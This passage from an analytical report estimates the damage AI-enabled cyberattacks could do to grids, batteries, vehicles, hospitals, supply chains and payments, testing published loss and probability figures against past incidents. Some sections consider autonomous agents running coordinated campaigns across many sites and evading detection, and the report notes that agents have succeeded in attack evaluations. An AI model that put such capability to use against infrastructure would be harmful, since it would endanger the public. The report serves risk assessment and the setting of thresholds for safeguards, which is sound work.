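| Implied length of blackout | 3 to 15 days | 7 to 34 hours |

The loss per person is about ten times higher in Texas than in Britain, which is hard to explain unless the Texan blackout lasts much longer. A three-day blackout is believable if the whole grid has to restart. A fifteen-day blackout would probably require damaged equipment or repeated attacks, yet Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, says the attack wouldn't even damage the batteries. So the lower half of the Texas range is more plausible than the upper half.

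Centrii's estimate of the probability is much weaker. It gives a 92% chance of at least one attack affecting a million or more people by 2031. The chance falls to 78% if companies gradually improve their security, and to 61% if strict standards and regular drills become compulsory. No attack on that scale has ever happened, yet 92% over five years implies a chance of about 40% each year.

The figure comes from 10,000 runs of a simulation, but more runs don't make its assumptions more accurate. Centrii assumed how often attackers would succeed, and that their capability would grow by 15% a year and installed storage by 25 to 35%. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* observes that the result reflects these inputs at least as much as the grid. It also points out that Centrii gives two estimates of how many batteries an attacker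 would need, which differ by a factor of about 100, without reconciling them. One is for a regional grid and the other for all of Texas, but that alone hardly explains such a large gap.

The 15% assumption may be too low, given how quickly AI agents improved in 2026. But faster progress by attackers wouldn't make the 92% figure reliable if the starting success rates were far too high, and there are no real attacks to check those rates against.

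Centrii's argument for more spending also depends on the probability of an attack. Centrii estimates that bringing the Texas batteries up to a recognised security standard would cost $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion. If this cut the chance of an attack from 92% to 61%, it would prevent $4 billion to $20 billion in expected losses, so the spending would be clearly worthwhile. If the true chance were 5% and fell by the same proportion, the upgrade would prevent only $0.2 billion to $1.1 billion in expected losses.

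The Internet Governance Project's *Battery Energy Storage Systems from China* reaches almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that even in the worst case, an attack on a Chinese-made battery would affect that battery and not the overall grid. This is reasonable for a single site. Brattle's *Securing Battery Energy Storage Systems from Cyberthreats* (2025) puts the revenue lost when an attack forces one large American battery offline at up to $1.2 million, which is a problem for its owner but not for society. The argument is less convincing for many batteries at once. One company may control hundreds of megawatts of storage at sites with different owners, and an attack on that company could affect all of them.

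Investigators might also take a long time to recognise such an attack. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, a panel of 49 experts took until March 2026 to publish its final explanation, which was a combination of technical faults rather than a cyberattack. Some of the first power plants to disconnect had not made important recordings. If a government cannot tell for months whether it has been attacked, the threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent.

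### Vehicles, drones and robots

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled a Jeep on an American highway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile network that connected them blocked the access the researchers had used. No criminal is publicly known to have used a similar attack to cause a crash.

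Suppose that an attack stopped a million cars at a busy hour, when a tenth of them were on the road, and that one in every thousand moving cars crashed fatally. On these invented numbers, about 100 people would die. That would pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries but not OpenAI's threshold of thousands. The stopped cars would also block roads and delay ambulances. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets and obstructed traffic, although nobody had hacked them.

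Access to a car's online services doesn't usually give an attacker control of its steering or brakes. In 2024 researchers found a flaw in a Kia website that would have let them locate, unlock and start millions of cars, but not drive them. Those abilities would be very useful to a thief or stalker, but not to somebody trying to cause mass casualties.

So far, hijacked robots are more useful for spying than for violence. In 2024 hackers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in American homes, chased a dog with one and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. Consumer drones are poor targets for mass hijacking, because few are in the air at any moment and most can fly for only about half an hour. The danger will grow if heavier robots become common in homes and warehouses, especially if one company can send commands to all of them.

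### What an agent adds to ordinary botnet software

Simple programs already seize devices by the million. Mirai seized devices with weak passwords, without using AI, and its creators were barely out of their teens. An agent would therefore add least to flooding attacks, because criminals already have more devices than they need to flood most targets. *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Netscout cited AI-coordinated botnets as a reason to double its defensive capacity to 33 Tbps. But Netscout sells that defence, and there is little public evidence that AI has made flooding attacks much worse.

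Agents could widen the range of devices that attackers can use. Connected devices come in thousands of models with different software, and until now it has rarely been worth a skilled person's time to study an unpopular one. An agent could work through them one after another. In early 2026, a man who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller used Claude to study how the vacuum communicated. He found that he could also reach about 7,000 other people's machines, including their cameras. He did not intend to attack anyone, and the weakness was DJI's, but the AI did work that had previously required a specialist.

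An agent might also work out what each seized device was connected to and use it accordingly, whereas ordinary botnet software treats a hospital camera and a garage camera alike. It could also rebuild a botnet after a police operation faster than people can. Most seized devices are far too weak to run a capable AI model, so the agent would still need servers to run on, though the devices could help to hide those servers.

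Even an agent would find it difficult to control the devices precisely. An attacker who breaks into a smart heater may control its internet connection but not its heating element, which often has a separate controller and a mechanical cut-out. The attacker may not know where the heater is, whether it is already on or how quickly it will respond. Air conditioners, for example, take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which Soltan and colleagues list as an obstacle to a sudden jump in demand. An agent could learn some of this by studying each model and watching how it behaves, but it could not easily rehearse an attack on a whole grid without revealing itself.

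Companies that manage fleets of batteries or vehicles already know where each one is and have systems that make thousands of them act together. An agent that broke into such a company could do more physical harm than one that had seized far more unrelated devices. But a single security team could notice the intrusion and cut off the agent's access, whereas no one is watching over millions of household cameras.

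## Could an agent cause blackouts, explosions or other physical destruction?

An agent could probably stop a power plant or black out part of a city for a few hours, because human hackers have already done both. Wrecking the equipment is much harder, and hackers have rarely managed it. A $100 billion blackout would be roughly ten thousand times larger than the best-documented one that hackers have caused. Britain's Ministry of Defence, quoted in The Stack's *AI cyberattacks will wreak "existential" damage, Ministry of Defence warns*, says that no cyber operation has yet caused large-scale death or destruction, though it thinks future ones may well do significant collateral damage.

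### Why stopping a plant is easier than breaking it

Engineers design most industrial plants to stop when something goes wrong. If a sensor gives an impossible reading, or operators no longer trust their screens, the safe response is usually to shut down. An attacker who only wants a stoppage can therefore succeed by causing confusion, sometimes without reaching the industrial controls. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline closed its American fuel pipeline as a precaution after criminals attacked its office computers with ransomware.

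To break the equipment, an attacker has to find a way to damage it that its safeguards don't prevent. Some of those safeguards are mechanical, and no command sent over a network can weaken the spring in a relief valve. Finding a way takes someone who understands both the machine and the particular plant, since two plants with the same turbine may have different valves and settings.

The attack also needs testing. An attacker can test a wiper on a spare laptop, but testing whether a set of commands will destroy a compressor requires a similar compressor or an extremely good simulation. An untested attack is likely to trip a safeguard, which stops the plant and brings in investigators. The attacker may then lose access that took months to gain.

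### Stuxnet, Ukraine and TRITON

The best-known success is Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010. It attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and probably ruined about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 there. According to CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, people had only imagined such an attack before Stuxnet. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built it, and press reports say they tested it on centrifuges of the same type.

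Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Stuxnet only delayed the program, although two of the world's most capable states had apparently spent years on this attack against a single site. It also spread to many thousands of computers elsewhere, which exposed the operation.

The Ukrainian blackouts did less damage to equipment but affected far more people. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks. Staff restored power by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* cites a study by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which concluded that this return to manual control had largely limited the harm.

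A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that they had also tried to cause lasting damage to equipment but failed because of mistakes in their code.

In 2017 intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malicious software, now called TRITON, on the plant's safety computers, which are designed to shut the process down before it becomes dangerous. If the intruders had disabled those computers and then caused a fault, they could have set off an explosion or released toxic gas. Instead, an error in their code made the safety computers stop the plant, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. Nobody was hurt. In 2022 the United States announced charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute over the intrusion.

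The failure of the TRITON attack is only partly reassuring. Many modern safeguards are computers, which an attacker may be able to reach if the plant has connected them to a network. Mechanical safeguards would still work, but some hazards don't have one.

Some processes on land can't simply stop either. In 2014 Germany's cybersecurity agency reported that intruders at an unnamed steelworks had prevented a blast furnace from shutting down properly, which caused massive damage. In 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked an Iranian steelworks and published a video of molten steel spilling there.

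An agent would make some of this work much easier. It could read stolen manuals and engineering drawings far faster than a person, and it might supply knowledge that an attacker would otherwise need to recruit an engineer for. Claude Mythos Preview's success in AISI's Cooling Tower test suggests that models can already work with industrial control systems. But the agent would still have to find out how real equipment responds. Better simulations might help, though an attacker could only learn how accurate they were by trying the attack.

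### Attacks on energy and water in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on physical infrastructure became more frequent and more ambitious in these two years, but they hardly affected the public:

| Date | Target | Effect on the site | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A dam in Bremanger, Norway | Water flowed through an opened valve for about four hours | No injuries |
| December 2025 | At least 30 Polish wind and solar farms | Grid operators lost remote contact, but generation continued | No power cuts |
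| December 2025 | A large Polish heat and power plant | Security software blocked a wiper | No loss of heat |
| December 2025 | A smaller Polish heat and power plant | A steam turbine stopped for a short time | No loss of heat |
| July 2026 | A small British power plant | Offline for four days | No noticeable effect on supply |
| July 2026 | More than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and others in six more states | Network intrusions | No known requests in Minnesota to change water use |

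The Polish campaign was the most serious. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares it to arson because the attackers' only aim was destruction. They struck during snowstorms, and the large heat plant supplied almost half a million customers. A successful attack there could have left people without heating in dangerous cold. They had been inside that plant's network for a long time before they tried to erase its computers.

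The attackers ruined the software on control devices at the wind and solar farms in a partly automated operation, but the turbines and solar panels kept producing electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted generation too. The Polish grid would have remained stable even if they had stopped all 30 farms.

In August 2026 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed the attack on the smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. The attackers stopped its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. Operators reacted quickly and kept supplying heat. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in, so a plant may resume work long before anyone knows whether it is safe from a second attack.

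Experts disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska's evidence points to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different Russian group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026).

The evidence for the British case is weaker. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, relays a newspaper's account from unnamed sources. A government minister confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but didn't name the generator. A four-day stoppage is long for the plant's owner, but the grid could easily replace the output of one small plant.

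The water attacks took place on 26 and 27 July and resembled earlier intrusions that officials had attributed to hackers affiliated with Iran (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). They reportedly reached seven states (Shea, 2026, *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*). In December the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group, was becoming bolder and more destructive and had begun a new campaign against the energy sector (Geller, 2026, *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers*).

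A blackout in Venezuela on 3 January 2026 may be an exception to this pattern of minor effects. Fortune (2026) attributed it to an American cyber operation that accompanied military action. If that account is right, a leading military power can cause a blackout at a chosen moment. Russia tried something similar in October 2022, when its Sandworm unit timed a cyberattack on Ukraine's power supply to coincide with a mass missile strike, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

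In wartime, though, explosives are often an easier way to cut off power than hacking. In December 2026, Russian strikes caused long power cuts in Kyiv, while Russian hackers temporarily disabled the website residents used to find out about the outages, according to *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026).

### What a $100 billion blackout would require

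Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report for the research institute GovAI is the most detailed published analysis of an extreme case. Van der Merwe considers an AI-enabled attack on the American power grid that causes $100 billion in damage by cutting off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. Dividing the damage by 700 million person-days gives the figure of about $143 per person per day used in the comparison with Centrii's estimates.

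The accidental Northeast blackout of August 2003 offers a check on that figure. Knake says it left 50 million people without power for four days and cost $4 billion to $10 billion. That is $20 to $50 per person per day, or about $35 to $90 in today's money. But many people got their power back well before the fourth day. If the average outage lasted two days, the cost was about $70 to $180 per person per day, so $143 is reasonable. A longer blackout could also cost more per day, because food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel.

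GovAI says the $100 billion scenario involves four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, which means about 10,000 times as much. The 2015 attack in Ukraine allows a rough test. The table assumes that 200,000 people lost power for six hours, and it scales GovAI's scenario down by a factor of ten to represent a $10 billion attack:

| Blackout | People | Length | Person-days | Size relative to Ukraine in 2015 |
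|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 200,000 | 6 hours | 50,000 | 1 |
| $10 billion attack | 10 million | 7 days | 70 million | 1,400 |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | 50 million | Up to 4 days | Up to 200 million | Up to 4,000 |
| $100 billion attack | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million | 14,000 |

The result is close to GovAI's. If the outage lasted three hours, the ratio doubles to 28,000. If the Ukrainian figure counted customers, each a household of two or three people, the ratio falls to between 4,500 and 7,000. In either case, the ratio is roughly four orders of magnitude.

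The Venezuelan blackout could narrow the gap. If a cyberattack left a million people there without power for a day, GovAI's scenario would be 700 times as large, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

GovAI found no single, narrow technical skill that would make the attack possible if AI supplied it. Destructive worms, by contrast, seem to be limited mainly by a shortage of elite exploits. Warning signs are also harder to define for physical attacks, because a developer cannot test a model for one crucial skill and treat a pass as the warning.

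GovAI thinks the main constraint is operational capacity, because the attacker would have to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. In 2017, Knake wrote that even a smaller attack would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with broad expertise. But he also thought security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary.

Johansmeyer (2025), the insurance researcher who compiled the dataset of costly cyberattacks, is more sceptical. He argues that a lot must go wrong for an attack on the grid to achieve even partial success, and that fear of one may draw money away from more urgent threats. The Polish attacks support both Knake's main concern, that attackers could get in, and Johansmeyer's doubt that they could achieve much afterwards, since the attackers entered dozens of sites but didn't cut off anyone's power.

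### Why GovAI prefers a $10 billion threshold

AI developers use damage thresholds to decide when a model needs expensive safeguards. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards against that scenario. A model that enabled low-skilled attackers to carry it out would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most powerful states may already be able to carry out such an attack and fear retaliation, so it is unclear how a better model would affect what they did.

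Both arguments are sensible, but they cover only the weakest and strongest attackers. States such as Iran and North Korea lie in between, and groups linked to Iran are suspected in several of the 2026 attacks. An agent that gave such a state the skills of a large extra team could matter more than one that helped a hobbyist or a superpower. The argument about other risks holds only if developers have good tests for those risks and act on the results.

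GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier and thinks they may provide more useful thresholds. The 2003 blackout supports this view, because a software fault in an alarm system, overgrown trees and some bad decisions were enough to cause a loss of several billion dollars by accident. But operators restored power within days, and an attacker would have to make the outage last longer or affect more people to cause far more than $10 billion in damage.

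Smaller attacks can also be costly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a scenario in which about a million customers lose power and the attacker aims to cause billions of dollars in direct losses. If each customer represents 2.5 people and each person loses $143 a day, the total is about $360 million a day. At that rate, losses would take nearly six days to reach $2 billion, so losses in the billions are plausible only if recovery is slow or the attack also damages equipment.

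A threshold in this range also gives AI developers an earlier warning. A model that could help with a $10 billion attack would probably appear before one that could help with a $100 billion attack, and the developer would have some time to respond.

### Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, gives a much larger estimate. In its scenario, hackers cut power to 93 million people across 15 American states and Washington, D.C. The blackout would cost $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion in claims, according to Insurance Journal.

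Lloyd's and GovAI assume that almost the same number of people lose power, but Lloyd's lowest estimate is about $2,600 per person and GovAI's is $1,000. *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion* explains that Lloyd's included physical damage and disrupted supply chains, and added up losses over five years, which accounts for part of the difference. In the Lloyd's scenario, some areas get their power back within a day, while others wait for weeks.

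The costs also depend on a generous assumption about how often the attackers succeed. They damage 50 generators in the basic version, about a tenth of those they target, and 100 in the extreme version. Attackers have seldom caused this kind of physical destruction even at one site. The scenario helps insurers estimate what such a blackout would cost, but it is weak evidence that anybody could cause one.

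Lloyd's placed the scenario within the range of once-in-200-year events that insurers should prepare for. Cambridge Judge Business School called it improbable but technically possible. The school's description is easier to defend, because there is no record of similar attacks from which to calculate a frequency. The scenario's 50 to 100 damaged generators are, however, consistent with GovAI's estimate that an attacker would have to succeed against dozens to hundreds of targets.

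### Would many copies of an agent solve the coordination problem?

GovAI's conclusion depends on coordination remaining difficult, but many copies of an agent might coordinate well. A large operation has to recruit people, train them and keep them informed, whereas copies of a model start with the same skills and can share what they learn almost at once. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned through the message board they improvised. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes a hypothetical attack so well coordinated and widespread that American officials doubt a single adversary could have launched it.

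An agent could save a great deal of labour. If attacking an important site takes ten specialists, attacking 100 sites would take 1,000 people, the size of an OC5 operation. The median Zero Energy run cost $168. If an industrial site cost an agent 100 times as much, 100 sites would cost about $1.7 million, which is closer to the budget of a well-known criminal group than to that of a leading state. The multiplier of 100 is a guess, but even at 1,000 the total would be only about $17 million.

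Attackers have already reached dozens of sites in coordinated campaigns, at the Polish wind and solar farms and at the water systems in Minnesota. But the Polish farms were too small to disrupt the grid, and small water utilities often have little protection. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior energy official, on rural American utilities with one person working on IT. To cause a large blackout, attackers would have to succeed at many sites that are more important and probably better defended.

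The attacker would also have to stay hidden at all of those sites until the attack began. Suppose that an agent has entered 100 sites, and that each site has an independent chance of noticing it every month:

| Time spent in the networks | Each site's chance of noticing per month | Chance that no site notices |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1% | 0.2% |
| One week | 1% | 79% |
| One week | 10% | 9% |

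If agents could cut the preparation from months to days, they would be much less likely to be discovered, unless working faster made them easier to notice. Discovery at one site might not stop the operation, because the other sites would still have to be warned and then act. Some of the preparation may already be done. Fitzsimmons thinks hackers have probably entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting for a time of their choosing, though he said the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid.

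Agents are also becoming more reliable. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) concluded in June that the leading AI systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed Zero Energy run, although no defenders were trying to stop it.

Running more copies of an agent helps least with the physical side of the attack. If a model wrongly predicts how a turbine will respond, a thousand copies of it will probably make the same mistake. Every failed attempt could also alert operators at other plants that use the same equipment. An agent could learn from its failures, but it would have few chances before operators began disconnecting their systems.

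Coordination is therefore a barrier today, but probably not a lasting one. Agents are already good at much of the work that makes a large operation expensive, and further progress could remove most of the remaining labour cost within a few years. The need to understand and test physical effects will probably remain a barrier for longer, so the more likely early result is widespread, temporary disruption in which many plants stop at once but most of the equipment survives.

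### Ships, aircraft and the limits of stopping safely

Vehicles in motion are the main exception to the rule that physical systems fail safely. The danger is greatest for aircraft in flight and for large ships that lose power near a bridge or a crowded harbour.

Ciaran Martin (2025), the first head of Britain's NCSC, thinks hackers can easily cause mayhem in transport, but not mass casualties. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely. Trains should stop when their signals fail. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* explains that aviation safety depends on much more than computers, including pilots and ground staff who can act when the computers fail.

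A failure in November 2026 followed the same pattern. The US Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for hours after problems during an equipment upgrade, according to *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026). Officials found no evidence of an attack. The stoppage was expensive and annoying, but it was safe because the planes stayed on the ground.

Martin's examples are convincing for systems on the ground but are weaker evidence about a fault in the vehicle itself. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Both crews fought to regain control, but the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. Replacing the bridge will cost more than $4 billion.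 Hacking caused neither the crashes nor the collision, but both cases show that crews cannot always correct a technical failure in time.

It would be difficult for an agent to deliberately crash an airliner or cause a disastrous ship collision. Aircraft makers separate flight controls from passenger systems and test them far more strictly than ordinary software, and no hacker is publicly known to have brought down an airliner. Ships vary much more in age and quality, and some have weaker protection, but whether a ship that loses control causes a disastrous collision depends on where it is at the time.

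One large airliner can carry more than 300 people, so a single crash could pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Reaching OpenAI's threshold of thousands would probably take around ten such crashes. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of its second crash, which suggests that they would limit the toll of a slow attack. They could do much less about one that hit many aircraft at once.

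People may also play a smaller role in these systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that human operators are a barrier between a hacked computer and its physical effects, and help systems recover. If companies replace them with AI, an attacker who deceives or takes over that AI may face no independent check. For example, a ship without a crew has nobody aboard to start an engine by hand.

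## How would the damage spread through the economy and society?

The damage would spread mainly through suppliers that many organisations share, and through small firms that depend on one large customer. Past failures of this kind have interrupted fuel deliveries, medical payments and car production, usually for days or weeks. The best estimates of the losses are in the billions of dollars. A loss in the trillions, which no attacker has come close to causing, would require the failure of something that has no quick substitute, such as a major payment system.

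Four cases show the main ways the damage could spread. The first was an accident and the other three were attacks. Nobody has publicly linked an AI agent to any of them.

| Case | Reach | Duration | Best-known cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Most worked again within about a week | $5.4 billion, large US companies only |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Most US hospitals, and the data of 192.7 million people | Weeks to months | $3.1 billion, its owner only |
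| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A supplier of fuel to about 50 million people | Five days closed, with shortages for longer | $4.4 million, the ransom only |
| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | More than 5,000 British organisations | Five weeks stopped, normal output by mid-November | £1.9 billion, all of Britain |

### Shared software and shared suppliers

The American company CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that customers' computers installed automatically, causing them to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but the affected machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million.

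The update crashed fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, by Microsoft's count, but the disruption was wide because CrowdStrike's customers include many airlines, banks and hospitals. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) lists the update as a near miss, along with an error at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 that affected more than 1,000 companies. The $5.4 billion estimate, from the insurance analysts Parametrix, covers only the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide cost was certainly higher.

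The accident is good evidence of how many organisations one supplier can stop at once. A malicious update could do more damage per machine, because it could erase data as well as crash the machine, and the attacker would not publish repair instructions the same morning, as the supplier did. But the attacker would first have to break into a security company and send out the update unnoticed. Russian spies did something similar with SolarWinds, though they used their access to steal data rather than destroy it.

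Change Healthcare, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February 2024 criminals encrypted a large part of its systems. Hospitals' own computers still worked, so they could treat patients, but many could not bill for the treatment or get insurers' approval for further treatment.

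The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) surveyed about 1,000 hospitals three weeks later. Of these, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care. Over 80% had cash-flow problems, and nearly 60% of those estimated the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. The true percentages may be lower, because hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply and the association was asking the government for help at the time. Unless they are much lower, one company's failure still affected most of the country's hospitals.

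Other companies offered the same service as Change, but 67% of the hospitals said switching was difficult or very difficult, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*. A substitute that takes weeks to connect is little help to a clinic that has to pay its staff within days. AHA noted afterwards that how badly a hospital suffered depended partly on its cash reserves and on whether it already used a second supplier. UnitedHealth had restored most of the services by July.

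### Low stocks and worried customers

Colonial's pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company closed it on 7 May 2021 after the ransomware attack on its office computers, and restarted it on 12 May. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

Suppose that drivers normally buy one tank of fuel every ten days, and that filling stations hold enough for five days of normal sales, which is half a tank per car. If every driver tops up a half-full tank within two days, the stations sell their whole stock at two and a half times the normal rate, even though nobody is driving more. Attackers could cause this shortage without planning it or understanding how it happens.

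The $4.4 million ransom, about half of which the US government recovered, is a poor measure of the harm because it leaves out higher prices, the time people spent queuing and the journeys they did not make. Counting the five days of missing deliveries as a total loss would overstate the harm, because much of the unsold fuel reached drivers a week or two later.

Carmakers normally save money by keeping few parts in stock, with many arriving shortly before workers fit them. When a carmaker stops production, its suppliers therefore stop almost immediately too. Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its computers after an attack at the end of August 2025 and built no cars in Britain for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents, estimated the national cost at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to ITPro's *Former NCSC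 head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*.

Within a month of the cyber-attack on JLR, some small suppliers told a parliamentary committee that they would run out of cash in a week at most (Claims Journal, 2025). *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack* (Black Country Chamber of Commerce, 2025) reports a survey of 84 firms in the region by three local chambers of commerce. Of these firms, 77% reported harm, 35% had cut hours or sent staff home, and 14% were already making people redundant. Some had no direct link to JLR's supply chain. Firms in difficulty were more likely to answer this quick survey, but lay-offs after less than four weeks show that small suppliers cannot withstand such a disruption for long.

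The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR so that money would keep reaching suppliers. JLR had not drawn on the loan by the end of March 2026 (JLR, 2026), so none of that money could have saved a supplier that failed the previous autumn. The guarantee may still have reassured banks and suppliers, and JLR started a separate scheme that October to pay some suppliers early.

### Deaths in hospitals

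The best evidence that cyberattacks kill people comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It used the records of patients on traditional Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. An earlier draft counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals.

The difficulty is that patients who are in hospital on any given day are sicker, on average, than those who have recently gone home. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore make every attack look deadly. The researchers took the difference in death rates between these groups at the attacked hospitals, and subtracted the same difference at hospitals that had not been attacked. What remains is an estimate of the attack's effect, provided that the gap would otherwise have been similar in both sets of hospitals. They did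 this with two comparison groups, and repeated it without the two largest attacks:

| Comparison group | Extra deaths per 100 patients | 95% confidence interval | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 | 34% |
| Hospitals that criminals attacked later | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 | 38% |
| Similar hospitals, without the two largest attacks | 1.15 | −0.03 to 2.33 | 30% |

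The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Neprash and colleagues published. They are wide, so an increase of 10% and one of 55% would both fit the main result. The last row leaves out two attacks, and its interval just includes zero. But leaving them out removes about a quarter of the patients, and the estimate hardly changes.

I would be more cautious about what kind of deaths these were.

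The earlier draft found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. An attack may have hastened deaths that would have come within weeks anyway. It may also have delayed discharges, so that some people died in hospital instead of at home or in a hospice. Or the effect may be lasting but too small to detect over a longer period. The draft's estimates also differed from the published ones, with an increase of only 0.77 deaths per 100 patients for the first comparison group. An increase in hospital deaths is likely, but its size is uncertain.

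In 2023 the three researchers estimated that the attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over six years. The estimate excludes younger patients and everyone with other insurance. Across all the attacks, it is close to the 50 deaths or serious injuries that California's law requires from a single incident.

An autonomous agent could attack far more hospitals at once. At 1.27 extra deaths per 100 patients, 1,000 deaths would require about 79,000 patients to be in hospital when the attacks began, or roughly 400 hospitals with 200 patients each. Younger patients are less likely to die, so the number of hospitals would be higher. But that death rate comes from attacks that left most neighbouring hospitals working. Those neighbours took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths there. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and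 Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) cites an attack on four facilities that increased emergency visits nearby by 15%. If a whole region lost its computers, patients would have to travel further or wait, and the death rate could be higher.

Individual deaths are harder to attribute. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures. A year later King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation listed a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, among several contributing factors. The attack therefore probably contributed to the death, but the patient might have died without it. In a German case from 2020, prosecutors decided that a woman whose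 ambulance had been diverted from a hacked hospital would probably have died anyway.

### An attack on payments

Banks depend on incoming payments to make their own. If an attack stops a large bank from sending money but not from receiving it, cash piles up there and other banks run short. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2020 that such an attack on any one of the five most active American banks would seriously affect 38% of the rest of the network on average. The shortage would get worse if nervous banks held on to their cash.

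The largest published loss estimate for a cyberattack is for a hypothetical attack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies put the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan.

The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions, weighted by likelihood. The mildest costs $2.2 trillion and has 84% of the weight, while the most extreme costs $16 trillion. World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, so the average loss equals about 3% of a year's output. A loss that large, similar to the 2020 pandemic recession, is conceivable if payments fail in many countries for weeks, but not if banks restore them within a few days.

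The probabilities are less convincing. Lloyd's gives the three versions a combined chance of 3.94% over five years, which produces an expected loss of about $140 billion. But it also calls the mildest version, which has a probability of 3.32%, a one-in-30-year event. A one-in-30-year event has about a 16% chance of happening within five years. A 3.32% chance over five years would make it roughly a one-in-150-year event. The expected loss could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost five, even if the model's other assumptions are right.

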